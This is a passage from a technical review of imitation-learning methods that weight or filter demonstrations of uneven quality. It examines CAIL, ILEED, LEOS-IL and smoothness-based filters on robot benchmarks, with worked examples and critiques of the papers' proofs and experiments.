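The real step starts again from 0.2. The gradient is now $1.4 \times (-0.8) + 0.9 \times 0.2 = -0.94$, which takes $\theta$ to 0.294. The outer loss drops from 0.3 to 0.206, whereas a step with equal weights would have left it at 0.24.

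Two more rounds bring the weights to 2.06 and 0.56. The next trial step lands above 0.5, so the outer loss is zero and the weights stop changing. With those weights the learner settles at 0.79, but it would settle at 0.64 if $\nu$ were 1 instead of 5. The judge said only that A was better, not by how much, so how closely the learner follows A depends on $\nu$. The full system is far more complicated, but its ranking loss also goes flat once the order is right.

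### What the convergence proof guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove that the outer loss never rises from one round to the next, on two conditions. The step size $\mu$ must be small enough, and the gradients of the two losses must point in sufficiently similar directions:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{out}}(\theta_{t+1})^\top \nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}(\theta_t, w_{t+1}) \;\geq\; C\,\lVert \nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}(\theta_t, w_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

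for some constant $C \geq 0$. The drivers satisfy this, since both losses call for more braking. The condition fails when a closer fit to the weighted demonstrations would make the ordering worse. The proof, in the *Appendix of Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021), handles that case by leaving the learner where it is. The loss cannot rise if the learner doesn't move, but it won't fall either.

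A second theorem shows that, over $T$ rounds, the smallest expected squared gradient of the outer loss with respect to the weights is at most of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. But a gradient of zero identifies the best weights only if the outer loss is convex in them, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The proof also sets the trial step size $\mu$ proportional to $1/T$. Because the weights affect the outer loss only through the trial step, a smaller step means a smaller gradient, however poor the weights are. One line of the proof bounds the gradient by a constant times $\mu$, which alone makes its square shrink faster than the theorem requires. The case for CAIL therefore has to rest on the experiments.

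### CAIL on simulated and real robots

Each experiment used demonstrations that ranged from failures to near-optimal behaviour. The robot arms had to pick up a bottle, carry it round an obstacle and set it down on a platform. The table gives the average total reward (higher is better) and the real arm's success rate over 100 trials. AIRL weights all demonstrations equally.

| Method | Reaching | Four-legged walking | Simulated arm | Real arm | Real-arm success |
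|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL | −7.8 | 3,826 | −62.9 | −34.3 | 100% |
| 2IWIL | −23.1 | 3,474 | −120.6 | −52.4 | 83% |
| AIRL | −25.9 | 3,016 | −237.0 | −597.8 | 33% |
| T-REX | −66.4 | −1,868 | −1,933.9 | −2,003.7 | 0% |
| D-REX | −78.1 | −2,468 | −1,817.2 | −1,538.1 | 0% |

CAIL has the best average on all four tasks, but its lead over 2IWIL is not statistically significant for walking (p = 0.14) or for the simulated arm (p = 0.097), where both methods succeeded in every trial. Zhang and colleagues report significant leads on the other two tasks, but they tested against T-REX for reaching and AIRL for the real arm. They call these the closest competitors, although the figures in their appendix show that 2IWIL was closer on both tasks. CAIL's leads over 2IWIL there are large compared with the variation between runs, so they would probably also be significant if tested.

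2IWIL was also at a disadvantage because it needs confidence scores and none were available. Zhang and colleagues instead converted the rankings into evenly spaced scores, which they concede are unlikely to be accurate. The comparison shows that CAIL makes better use of a ranking than 2IWIL, but not which method would perform better if 2IWIL had good scores.

The number of ranked demonstrations hardly affected CAIL's performance. On the reaching task, it scored −8.0 when the judge had ranked only two of the 200 demonstrations and −7.8 when the judge had ranked them all. T-REX improved from −83.7 to −27.2 over the same range. A single comparison may have been enough for CAIL because these demonstrations differed mainly in how close they were to optimal. One comparison seems unlikely to be enough to sort demonstrators who differ in several respects at once.

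### Cruder labels and fewer questions

Kuhar and colleagues used the labels good, okay and bad instead of rankings. Their method, Learning to Discern, cuts each labelled demonstration into short segments and trains a network to score segments from better demonstrations above segments from worse ones. It then scores the segments of unlabelled demonstrations and keeps the demonstrations with the most good segments, in effect giving each demonstration a weight of 0 or 1.

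Kuhar and colleagues tested their method on 300 simulated demonstrations of fitting a nut onto a peg, 50 from each of six people. When the labelled and unlabelled halves came from different people, 39 of the 50 demonstrations the method selected were good, compared with 18 in a random selection. Policies trained on its selection succeeded 44 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the random selection and 46 per cent for a perfect one. On a real robot that stacked blocks, success rose from 50 to 80 per cent, though over only ten trials. The labels covered half of the data in the nut-and-peg test, although Kuhar and colleagues describe them as sparse. The method also discards the whole of a poor demonstration, including any good parts.

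Asking which of two short clips is better requires still less of the judge. Cao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Limited Preference Aided Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, learn a reward $R$ from such choices, much as T-REX does, but use it to set weights:

$$w_i \propto e^{R_i / b}$$

These weights give the best trade-off between the average reward of the weighted data and its variety, with $b$ setting how much variety counts. If two demonstrations differ by 6 in reward, the better one gets about 2.7 times the weight of the other when $b$ is 6, and about 20 times when $b$ is 2. In the paper's tests, very small values of $b$ did badly because the learner imitated only a few demonstrations, and very large values did badly because it ignored hardly any.

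With 60 comparisons per task, the resulting policies beat the best original demonstration in 16 of 18 settings. On one walking task, two comparisons gave most of the benefit, and going beyond 20 added little. Weighting alone produced a policy about as good as the best demonstration. The method improves on that by periodically adding the learner's own best recent attempts to the data and collecting more comparisons.

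Cao and colleagues also examined why a learned reward may be good enough for weighting demonstrations but not for maximising directly. On a simulated running task, the learned reward's correlation with the true reward was 0.86 within the demonstrations, but 0.12 on behaviour recorded while a different algorithm was learning the same task. A reward learned from a few dozen comparisons may be accurate for recordings like those the judge saw, but not for the unfamiliar behaviour that a policy finds when it maximises the reward directly. That would also explain why T-REX did so badly on Zhang and colleagues' robot arms, where it had only ten ranked demonstrations to learn from.

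*TROFI* (2025) learns a T-REX reward from a ranked subset of a fixed dataset, then uses that reward to label every state in the dataset. *PN-GAIL* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) extends adversarial imitation to learn from both the optimal and the non-optimal behaviour in mixed demonstrations, as IC-GAIL also aims to do.

### When the judges disagree about the goal

Almost all of these tests had a correct answer to check against. The rankings for CAIL and most of those for T-REX came from the true reward. Cao and colleagues used a scripted program in place of a person, and left imperfect preferences to future work.

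The crowd workers who watched Atari games are the main exception, and even they had a written description of each game's goal. Brown and colleagues collected six answers per pair and kept the most common one, dropping the pair if the vote was tied or the most common answer was "not sure". Using the most common answer is reasonable when one recording did score higher.

If the same procedure is applied to the doctors' answers, and 60 per cent of judges favour the longest life while 40 per cent favour asking the patient first, six randomly chosen judges will produce a majority for the longest life 54 per cent of the time, a tie 28 per cent of the time, and a majority for asking first 18 per cent of the time. Removing the ties raises the share favouring the longest life from 60 per cent of judges to 75 per cent of labels before training starts. It also removes the pairs that divided the judges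 most evenly.

Rankings remove the difference between a cautious judge and a generous one, who agree on what is good but use the scale differently. They don't resolve disagreements between judges with different aims. If a doctor ranks answers by months of life gained, CAIL will learn to give little weight to doctors who ask first, and the outer loss will fall to zero just as it did for the two drivers. Using more labellers would spread the decision about what counts as good over more people, but someone still has to choose the labellers and tell them what to look for.

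## Can a learner find the better demonstrators without being told?

A curator with no judge to rank the demonstrations usually still knows who produced each one. Several methods try to identify the better demonstrators using only this information. The idea comes from medical statistics, where it works well under certain conditions.

### Three raters and no answer key

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rate from patient records in which observers answer the same question differently and nobody knows the true answer. In the model, as described in the documentation for Stan, a statistical programming language, each item has an unknown true category, each category has a prevalence, and each observer has a probability of giving each answer when a given category is the true one.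 To fit all of these, the EM algorithm estimates the true answers, scores the observers against those estimates, then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the better observers. It repeats this until the estimates stop changing.

The information comes from how often the raters agree. Suppose three raters answer yes-or-no questions, make their errors independently, and are right 90, 80 and 60 per cent of the time. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the first two agree on $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2$, or 74 per cent, of the questions. The first and third agree on 58 per cent, and the second and third on 56 per cent. If $p_i$ is rater $i$'s accuracy, $d_i = 2p_i - 1$, and $a_{ij}$ is the rate at which $i$ and $j$ agree, then $2a_{ij} - 1 = d_i d_j$. The three agreement rates therefore give

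$$d_1^2 = \frac{(d_1 d_2)(d_1 d_3)}{d_2 d_3} = \frac{0.48 \times 0.16}{0.12} = 0.64,$$

so $d_1$ is 0.8 and the first rater is right 90 per cent of the time. Two raters would give only one equation for two unknowns. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* recommends three observers for this reason.

However, $d_1 = -0.8$ also solves the equation. In that solution, the raters are right 10, 20 and 40 per cent of the time, and they agree exactly as often as before. A hospital would reasonably reject it by assuming that trained observers do better than a coin toss, but that assumption does not come from the agreement rates.

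Beliaev and colleagues explain that demonstrations are harder to compare than ratings. Several raters can label the same image, but two demonstrators may never visit the same state, and each action affects which states come next. Disagreement between demonstrators is also weaker evidence of a mistake, since several actions may be right, as with the drivers who pass an obstacle on opposite sides.

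### Experts with unsteady hands

VILD, by Tangkaratt and colleagues, assumes that every demonstrator is trying to do the same right thing. Demonstrator $k$ chooses the best action $a$ but carries out $u = a + \epsilon$, where the error $\epsilon$ is drawn from a bell curve whose width depends on the demonstrator. The algorithm estimates these widths together with a reward function and the action each demonstrator intended. The wider a demonstrator's error curve, the further the estimated intention can move from the recorded action toward actions that score higher under the current reward function.

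VILD accurately ranked ten simulated demonstrators that followed the same policy with different amounts of noise, although its noise estimates for the weakest were less reliable. On a running task, the policy it learned scored 4,559, compared with 1,244 for the best competing method.

A demonstrator can also be consistently wrong. In *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020) took bad demonstrations from partly trained programs and added no noise. VILD did poorly even when only about 10 per cent of the data was bad. They suspect this was because a partly trained program may repeat the same wrong action every time, whereas VILD is based on the assumption that poor demonstrators' actions vary. VILD did much better when they used bell-curve noise instead.

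### Expertise that depends on the situation

Beliaev and colleagues' method, ILEED (imitation learning by estimating expertise of demonstrators), allows a demonstrator to be good at some things and bad at others. It describes each state $s$ by a list of numbers $f(s)$, the state embedding, which gives how much each of several hidden skills matters there. A second list, $\omega_i$, gives how good demonstrator $i$ is at each skill. The demonstrator's expertise level in that state is

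$$\rho_i(s) = \sigma\big(\langle f(s), \omega_i \rangle\big),$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The demonstrator then acts on a mixture of the best policy $\pi^*$ and pure chance. With $|A|$ possible actions,

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1 - \rho_i(s)}{|A|}.$$

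For robots, whose actions are continuous, low expertise instead widens the spread of actions around the best ones.

Nobody supplies the skills, the expertise levels or the best policy. ILEED looks for the values of all three that make the recorded actions most probable:

$$\max_{\pi, f, \omega} \; \sum_i \sum_{(s,a) \in D_i} \log\left[\rho_i(s)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \frac{1 - \rho_i(s)}{|A|}\right]$$

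Here $D_i$ is the data from demonstrator $i$. If every expertise level is 1, this is ordinary behaviour cloning. Otherwise, each step affects the policy as if it had the weight

$$w = \frac{\rho_i(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\rho_i(s)\,\pi(a \mid s) + (1 - \rho_i(s))/|A|},$$

which is the probability that the step came from the best policy and not from chance. It is a confidence score that the learner works out for itself.

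An example from Beliaev and colleagues has three states, three actions and two demonstrators. The third state requires a skill that demonstrator 1 lacks. The best policy there takes the three actions 10, 10 and 80 per cent of the time. Demonstrator 2 follows this policy exactly, while demonstrator 1 takes the actions 30, 30 and 40 per cent of the time. Cloning averages the two and takes the third action 60 per cent of the time. ILEED can instead give demonstrator 1 an expertise level of 0.14 in that state, which accounts for the 40 per cent as $0.14 \times 0.8 + 0.86/3$. It then weights demonstrator 1's choices of the third action at 0.29 and demonstrator 2's at 1, and learns a policy that takes that action 80 per cent of the time. This fits the data better than cloning, with an average log-likelihood of −0.807 compared with −0.865.

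### When the best policy can be recovered

ILEED can fit the demonstrations well and still learn the wrong policy. Suppose the best policy in some state chooses three actions 80, 10 and 10 per cent of the time, and a demonstrator with expertise 0.5 follows it. The demonstrator will choose those actions about 57, 22 and 22 per cent of the time. Someone who perfectly followed a worse policy with those same percentages would produce the same data. ILEED could therefore learn a more random version of the best policy and assign everyone higher expertise to compensate.

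Beliaev and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the skills tie the states together tightly enough. Suppose the state embeddings are known, and the embedding of each state $s_0$ is a combination of others, $f(s_0) = \sum_k c_k f(s_k)$. A wrong policy can then fit only if there are factors $C_0, C_1, \ldots$, with $C_0 \neq 1$, such that

$$\sigma^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\rho_i(s_0)}{C_0}\right) = \sum_k c_k\, \sigma^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\rho_i(s_k)}{C_k}\right) \quad \text{for every demonstrator } i.$$

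$C_k$ is the factor by which ILEED would have to misestimate expertise in state $s_k$. Each extra demonstrator makes a coincidence less likely by adding an equation that the same factors must satisfy. The proof also assumes that the demonstrators err at random, that the learner can represent the best policy, and that every demonstrator has some chance of reaching every state.

In three of their four experiments, Beliaev and colleagues used a simpler version with a single expertise level per demonstrator. The guarantee does not cover this version, since setting all the factors equal satisfies every equation. This should do little harm, because adding uniform noise to a policy does not change which action is most probable, and a learner that always takes that action would behave the same way.

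### Thirteen wins and eight ties

Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7 per cent on average and by up to 60 per cent. Their tables cover 16 grid-world settings and seven robot settings. By the rounded scores in those tables, ILEED beats every rival in 13 settings, ties with the best in eight, and trails in two.

The grid-world demonstrators were copies of a trained policy with uniform noise added, exactly as the model assumes. ILEED did best where competent demonstrators were scarce. In an obstacle-avoidance task with one good demonstrator and nine almost random ones, it scored 0.91 and cloning scored 0.18. But in a door-unlocking task with the same mix, ILEED scored only 0.57 and adversarial imitation scored 0.96.

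The robot data came from six people, two in each of three groups labelled better, okay and worse, who used a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. Averaged over seven combinations of groups, ILEED succeeded 66.4 per cent of the time and the strongest cloning method 61.6 per cent. ILEED's advantage was 7 to 8 points when all the data came from one group and 3 to 4 points for pairs of groups, and it disappeared when all three were combined. If the advantage came from telling good operators from bad ones, it would more likely be larger when groups were combined. The pattern could be chance, since each setting had only three training runs, but the results are still only weak evidence that ILEED was finding the better people.

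Chess provides more direct evidence. Beliaev and colleagues divided players into five groups by rating and trained ILEED on their king-and-pawn endgames without giving it the ratings. Estimated expertise rose with rating, from 0.921 for the weakest group to 0.933 for the strongest, although the top two groups differed by only 0.0001. The learned policy played badly, losing an average of 3.27 pawns per move by Stockfish's evaluation, though cloning did worse, losing 4.00.

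The hidden skills mattered only in the last experiment, which chained three grid-world tasks together. Each of three demonstrators was expert at one task and acted almost randomly in the other two. ILEED scored 0.70, while the best demonstrator scored 0.44 and cloning scored 0.10. Without state embeddings, ILEED scored 0.19. When all three demonstrators were good at all three tasks, ILEED scored 0.89, slightly below their 0.94.

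### Counting on the majority

Other methods allow bad behaviour to follow a pattern, provided there is less of it than good behaviour. Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama's robust imitation learning (RIL) assumes that the share $\alpha$ of good steps in the data is more than half. It trains two classifiers to distinguish the demonstrations from an equal mix of the learner's own behaviour and demonstrated steps that look bad so far. Each classifier picks out bad steps for the other, so that neither trains on its own mistakes.

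Nobody tells the classifiers which steps are good. They learn it because of their loss function, which is symmetric, meaning that $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ is constant. If $\kappa$ is the share of the learner's behaviour that is already good, the classifier's expected loss is

$$\left(\alpha - \frac{\kappa}{2}\right) R + \text{constant},$$

where $R$ is the loss it would have if its task were to separate good steps from bad ones. As long as the bracket is positive, lowering the total loss also lowers $R$. Since $\kappa$ approaches 1 as the learner succeeds, $\alpha$ has to exceed 0.5. With only 40 per cent good data, the bracket becomes negative once $\kappa$ passes 0.8. From then on, the classifier with the lowest loss is the one that gets good and bad backwards.

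On four simulated robots, RIL outperformed the methods it was compared with when about 20 to 40 per cent of the data was bad. Tangkaratt and colleagues did not test it on data that was mostly bad. Zare and colleagues describe a cloning method with the same limit. It uses the policy from one round of training to weight the actions in the next, and reaches the best policy only if most of the demonstrations are optimal.

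Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*, introduced WGAIL, which calculates weights from quantities that adversarial imitation already produces:

$$w(s,a) = \left[\left(\frac{1}{D(s,a)} - 1\right)\pi(a \mid s)\right]^{\frac{1}{\beta + 1}}$$

$D$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a step came from the learner, $\pi$ is the learner's policy, and $\beta$ is a constant. A step gets a large weight when it clearly resembles the demonstrations and the learner is likely to take it. This weighting relies on good demonstrations being similar to one another while mistakes vary. *Self-Imitation Learning from Demonstrations (2022)* also says the method is based on the observation that better demonstrations tend to be more consistent.

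Wang and colleagues note that, under an approximation in their derivation, the learner imitates a lower-temperature version of the demonstrators' combined policy. WGAIL can therefore remove scattered errors, but like any majority vote, it reinforces errors that most demonstrators share.

### Guessing who made each step

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, set out to drop both assumptions, that bad behaviour is random and that good behaviour is in the majority. Their method is LEOS-IL, short for latent expertise and optimality scoring based imitation learning. It treats all demonstrators as drawing on the same two policies, a good one and a bad one. Demonstrator $i$'s steps are a mixture

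$$p_i(s,a) = \alpha_i\, p_{\text{good}}(s,a) + (1 - \alpha_i)\, p_{\text{bad}}(s,a),$$

so the demonstrators differ only in $\alpha_i$, the share of their steps that come from the good policy. The bad policy can be anything, as long as everyone shares it.

The method starts by training a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each step. This reveals something about quality because good steps come disproportionately from good demonstrators. Suppose there are two demonstrators with equal amounts of data, and 90 per cent of A's steps and 10 per cent of B's are good. A step that is certainly good then has a 0.9 chance of being A's, and one that is certainly bad has a 0.1 chance. In between, if $x$ is the probability that the step is good,

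$$P(\text{A produced it}) = 0.8x + 0.1.$$

A step that the classifier attributes to A with probability 0.7 therefore has an optimality score $x$ of 0.75. LEOS-IL generalizes this conversion to any number of demonstrators and trains the scores directly so that the converted values predict the demonstrators well.

The conversion requires the expertise levels, which are unknown, so LEOS-IL estimates them by turns with the scores:

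1. It gives each demonstrator a random expertise level between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. It trains the scoring model with those levels in the conversion formula.
3. It counts every step that scores above 0.5 as good, and sets each demonstrator's new level to the share of their steps that count as good.
4. It repeats the second and third steps for a fixed number of rounds. If the levels end up almost identical, it starts again from new random values.

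The proof that the scores are correct assumes that the expertise levels are already known, so it does not cover this alternation.

In the second stage, the learner practises in its environment and receives a reward of $-\log(1-x)$ for each step, where $x$ is the step's score from the scoring model. A score of 0.9 earns 2.3, and a score of 0.1 earns 0.1. The original scoring model was trained only on demonstrations and may score unfamiliar behaviour wrongly. LEOS-IL therefore keeps retraining it, treating the learner's own steps as bad, and uses it to reselect the best-scoring demonstrated steps. As the learner improves, its steps become hard to tell from good ones and the labels get worse, so LEOS-IL stops reselecting once the chosen set has settled. When reselection continued throughout training, the final score on a four-legged walking task was 2,130 instead of 6,085.

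Pan and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect scores may not lead to the best policy. A learner might earn more reward by repeating a few high-scoring steps than by completing the task, and their proof needs a condition that rules this out.

### Wide and low expertise

Pan and colleagues tested LEOS-IL with six simulated demonstrators who supplied 5,000 steps each. The demonstrators' expertise levels ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in the wide test and from 0.05 to 0.15 in the low test, where nine in ten steps were bad. The table gives average total reward. The last column shows results for adversarial imitation trained on only the good steps, which a real curator could not pick out without a judge.

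| Test and task | LEOS-IL | WGAIL | RIL | Adversarial, all data | ILEED | Cloning | Adversarial, good steps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, four-legged | 6,085 | 1,744 | 102 | 1,387 | 1,428 | 1,342 | 5,660 |
| Wide, running | 8,751 | 4,336 | 1,632 | 3,036 | 1,526 | 2,318 | 9,278 |
| Wide, swimming | 305 | 116 | 29 | 77 | 17 | 21 | 294 |
| Wide, two-legged | 3,959 | 665 | 1,187 | 949 | 440 | 308 | 3,703 |
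| Low, four-legged | 5,932 | 972 | 2 | 1,440 | 1,377 | 1,473 | 5,542 |
| Low, running | 7,335 | 3,976 | 964 | 3,163 | 3,768 | 3,754 | 9,194 |
| Low, swimming | 195 | 49 | 45 | 37 | 34 | 28 | 244 |
| Low, two-legged | 2,962 | 704 | 1,140 | 738 | 605 | 437 | 3,533 |

LEOS-IL beat every method that had to use all the data, usually by a large margin. In the wide test, it also estimated the expertise levels with average errors below 0.004. In the low test, it ranked the six demonstrators correctly but overestimated all their expertise levels. On the four-legged task, it estimated levels of 0.15 to 0.25 when the true levels were 0.05 to 0.15, and only 52 per cent of the steps it classified as good were good. Retraining during practice raised that share to 98 per cent.

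Comparing LEOS-IL with ILEED and plain cloning is less informative than it looks, because the latter two learn offline, from the recordings alone, whereas LEOS-IL had about three million steps of practice. Both offline methods were also unstable. On the wide swimming task, ILEED peaked at 345 during training, above LEOS-IL's final 305, and then dropped to 17. Nobody could have identified that peak without knowing the true reward. Comparing ILEED with plain cloning is more informative, since neither practised. They scored about the same on most tasks, so estimating expertise helped little when the bad behaviour was not random.

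The data also suited LEOS-IL. All the good steps came from one fully trained program and all the bad ones from an early version of it, so there was a single shared bad policy. Real demonstrators make different kinds of mistakes, and they may be recognisable by traits unrelated to quality. If one driver always passes obstacles on the left and another on the right, a model trained to tell them apart could learn to score the side they choose instead of their skill.

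LEOS-IL's second stage also relied on outside information, because someone must choose what share of the steps to select as good. Pan and colleagues set this to the true share, which was 10 per cent in the low test. Selecting 5 per cent made almost no difference on the four-legged task, but selecting 20 per cent cut the score from 5,932 to 1,757. A curator who relied on LEOS-IL's own estimates of expertise would have chosen about 20 per cent.

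### Good and bad change places

The two solutions for the three raters have a counterpart here. Suppose that at a crossing, driver A brakes 80 per cent of the time and driver B 30 per cent. Two explanations fit:

| | Braking is good | Not braking is good |
|---|---|---|
| Good policy | always brakes | never brakes |
| Bad policy | never brakes | always brakes |
| A's expertise | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B's expertise | 0.3 | 0.7 |
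| How often A brakes | $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8$ | $0.2 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$ |
| How often B brakes | $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0 = 0.3$ | $0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.3$ |

If each driver crosses ten times, and A brakes eight times and B three times, the probability of any particular record of this kind is

$$0.8^8 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.3^3 \times 0.7^7 \approx 0.000015$$

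under either explanation. This holds for any mixture of two policies. Exchanging the good policy with the bad one, and every $\alpha_i$ with $1 - \alpha_i$, only changes the order in which the two terms are added. More recordings would pin down the 80 and the 30 per cent more precisely and still fit both explanations equally well. Nor would recruiting more drivers help.

Other explanations also fit. For example, the good policy might brake 90 per cent of the time and the bad one 10 per cent, with A's expertise at 0.875 and B's at 0.25. Pan and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that some steps come only from the good policy and others only from the bad one, but the two explanations in the table remain possible.

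LEOS-IL therefore needs an expert. It shows the expert a few steps with their predicted labels, and if most of the labels are wrong, it reverses all the scores and expertise levels. Pan and colleagues used five queries in their main experiments and found that one worked about as well. In the wide test, more than 99 per cent of the labels were right once the two groups had the correct names, so checking almost any single step would be enough. One query is riskier in the low test, where accuracy was between 86 and 97 per cent. At 86 per cent, checking one randomly chosen step would give the wrong answer 14 per cent of the time, while going by the majority of five would do so about 2 per cent of the time.

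The other methods don't need to be told which demonstrators are better because they already assume how good and bad demonstrators differ. RIL assumes that the larger group is good. VILD and ILEED assume that bad behaviour is noisy, so a random policy cannot take the place of the good one. When both groups behave consistently, that assumption can't distinguish them. Suppose one driver always brakes and another never does. ILEED can treat either as the expert and the other as acting at random. With equal amounts of data, both fits have an average log-likelihood of −0.35. If the first driver supplied 60 per cent of the data, treating that driver as the expert gives −0.28 and treating the other as the expert gives −0.42, so ILEED would favour the driver who supplied more data.

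The doctors who disagree about the aim of treatment are consistent in this way. Suppose some almost always recommend the treatment that gives the longest life, others almost always ask the patient first, and a few do both. LEOS-IL could separate the two kinds of answer and estimate each doctor's share of each, quite possibly very accurately. It would then show an expert one answer. If the expert favours the longest life, the doctors who ask first would get expertise levels near 0. An expert who favours asking would reverse every level, even though the recordings and the model's fit to them would be the same.

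## Does filtering out poor demonstrations improve the learner?

Most curators score each demonstration, discard the lowest-scoring ones and train an ordinary cloning algorithm on the rest, which is simpler than the methods above. Filtering can be used with any learner and only has to be done once, before training, but the same filter can help one learner and harm another.

### Six operators, three levels of skill

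For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues recorded six people operating a simulated robot arm. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each gave 50 demonstrations per task. All six completed the tasks, but the less skilled operators took longer. The dataset, robomimic, has become a standard test for filters, and ILEED's robot experiments used part of it.

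The table gives success rates in per cent for two tasks, putting a can in a bin and fitting a square nut onto a rod. Plain cloning chooses each action from the current state alone, while the version with memory also uses the preceding states.

| Training data | Can, plain | Can, memory | Nut, plain | Nut, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse operators (100) | 56.7 | 92.0 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| Okay operators (100) | 72.0 | 95.3 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
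| Better operators (100) | 83.3 | 99.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| Worse and better (200) | 76.0 | 100.0 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| Okay and better (200) | 90.7 | 100.0 | 56.7 | 74.0 |
| All six operators (300) | 86.0 | 100.0 | 52.7 | 78.0 |

On the nut task, keeping only the better operators' demonstrations would raise plain cloning's score from 52.7 to 58.7 per cent but lower the score of the learner with memory from 78.0 to 66.0 per cent. The learner with memory improved whenever Mandlekar and colleagues gave it more data, even from the worst operators.

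Good demonstrations are still better than the same number of mixed ones. With 200 nut demonstrations from one experienced operator, the learner with memory succeeded 84.0 per cent of the time, about ten points more than with either mixture of 200. But a curator who already has the mixture can only keep or drop the poor half, not exchange it for a good one.

### Smoothness or speed?

Few datasets come with skill labels, so a filter needs some other score. The easiest scores to compute describe the motion. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, averaged over the recording, and path length is the distance the robot's hand travels. Spectral arc length (SAL) splits the hand's speed into frequencies and measures how long and jagged the resulting spectrum is. Trajectory-envelope distance (TED) fits a smooth curve to each stretch between openings and closings of the gripper, then measures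 how far the hand strays from that curve. Low values are supposed to indicate a good demonstration.

In *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, Bassi (2026) tested these scores on robomimic. The usual measure of a filter's accuracy, AUROC, is the probability that the filter ranks a random good demonstration above a random bad one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is exactly backwards. On the can task, SAL distinguished better operators from worse ones with an AUROC of 0.95. Duration alone scored 0.96, because the worse operators took 304 steps on average and the better ones 143. Among demonstrations of 140 to 175 steps, SAL fell to 0.63 and jerk rose from 0.58 to 0.90. Only seven of those demonstrations came from worse operators, but the same reversal occurred on the nut task.

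A score that measures duration may still be useful if poor operators are slow, but not if failures take as long as successes. Bassi also examined 3,900 machine-generated demonstrations of the can task, all exactly 150 steps long, of which 18 per cent succeeded. Jerk identified the successes with an accuracy of 0.71, SAL with 0.45 and TED with 0.38. Cloning on half of the demonstrations (1,950) gave a success rate of 38 per cent in an unfiltered control and 36 per cent with a random selection. The half with the best TED scores gave 24 per cent. The halves with the best SAL and jerk scores each gave 33 per cent, which was not clearly different from no filtering. Cloning on only the 716 successful demonstrations gave 89 per cent.

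Filtering by jerk worked much better with a diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. It raised success from 12 to 21 per cent across five training runs. The filter selected the same demonstrations as before, so whether they were the right ones to keep depended on the learner.

A newer score, from Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, adds up the power of the hand's movements over all frequencies:

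$$W = \sum_{d} \sum_{\Omega} |X_d(\Omega)|^2$$

Here $X_d(\Omega)$ is the Fourier transform of the hand's position along axis $d$, which gives the strength of the movement at frequency $\Omega$. The filter discards the demonstrations with the highest $W$. In eight simulated settings, discarding half the data this way raised average success from 58 to 74 per cent, compared with 72 per cent when filtering by human skill labels. Nearly all the improvement came from a dataset recorded by 15 untrained users, where success rose from 25 to 55 per cent. On robomimic it rose from 90.5 to 93.5 per cent.

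Sojib and colleagues also asked five older adults to teach a real robot to open a microwave. The robot's average success rate was 15 per cent when it learned from all their demonstrations and 38 per cent after filtering, although each figure is based on only 20 trials per person.

It is doubtful that $W$ measures smoothness. The formula gives no extra weight to high frequencies, and by Parseval's theorem the total power over all frequencies depends only on the positions $x_d(t)$ and the number of samples $T$:

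$$\sum_{\Omega} |X_d(\Omega)|^2 = T \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_d(t)^2$$

Tracing the same path equally smoothly at half the speed doubles both $T$ and the sum of squares, so $W$ becomes about four times as large. A small tremor hardly changes $W$. As published, the score is therefore closer to a measure of duration, which would explain why it works so well on recordings by slow, hesitant novices. Sojib and colleagues compared it with jerk and path length, but not with duration alone.

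### Predictable actions

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, introduced DemInf, which scores a demonstration by how much it contributes to the mutual information between states $S$ and actions $A$:

$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid S)$$

$H(A)$ is the entropy of the actions, or how varied they are overall. $H(A \mid S)$ is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the state is known. The score is high when demonstrators do different things in different situations but the same thing whenever a situation recurs.

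Suppose a traffic light is red half the time. If drivers always stop at red and go at green, the mutual information between the light's colour and their actions is 1 bit. It falls to 0.28 bits if they do the right thing only 80 per cent of the time, and to zero if they stop at every light. But it is also 1 bit if they always stop at green and go at red. DemInf therefore works only if poor demonstrators are erratic, or at least differ from the rest.

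DemInf estimates the score by compressing states and short sequences of actions into small vectors, comparing each step with its nearest neighbours, and averaging over the steps of a demonstration. Hejna and colleagues assume that every demonstration completes the task, and they recommend removing long pauses first because a robot that stands still is perfectly predictable.

Hejna and colleagues found that, with camera images as input, training on the demonstrations DemInf selected raised success on the can task by more than 10 per cent compared with using all the data. On the nut task, DemInf was the only filter they tested that improved on the full dataset. They also recorded demonstrations on a real robot, half of them deliberately poor. Training on the filtered half beat training on a random half on both tasks, but using all the data was slightly better still for putting a pen in a cup.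 They suggest that the learner needed more data to interpret the images in this harder task, even if the actions in that data were poor. Each figure came from only 15 trials.

### How one demonstration changes the policy

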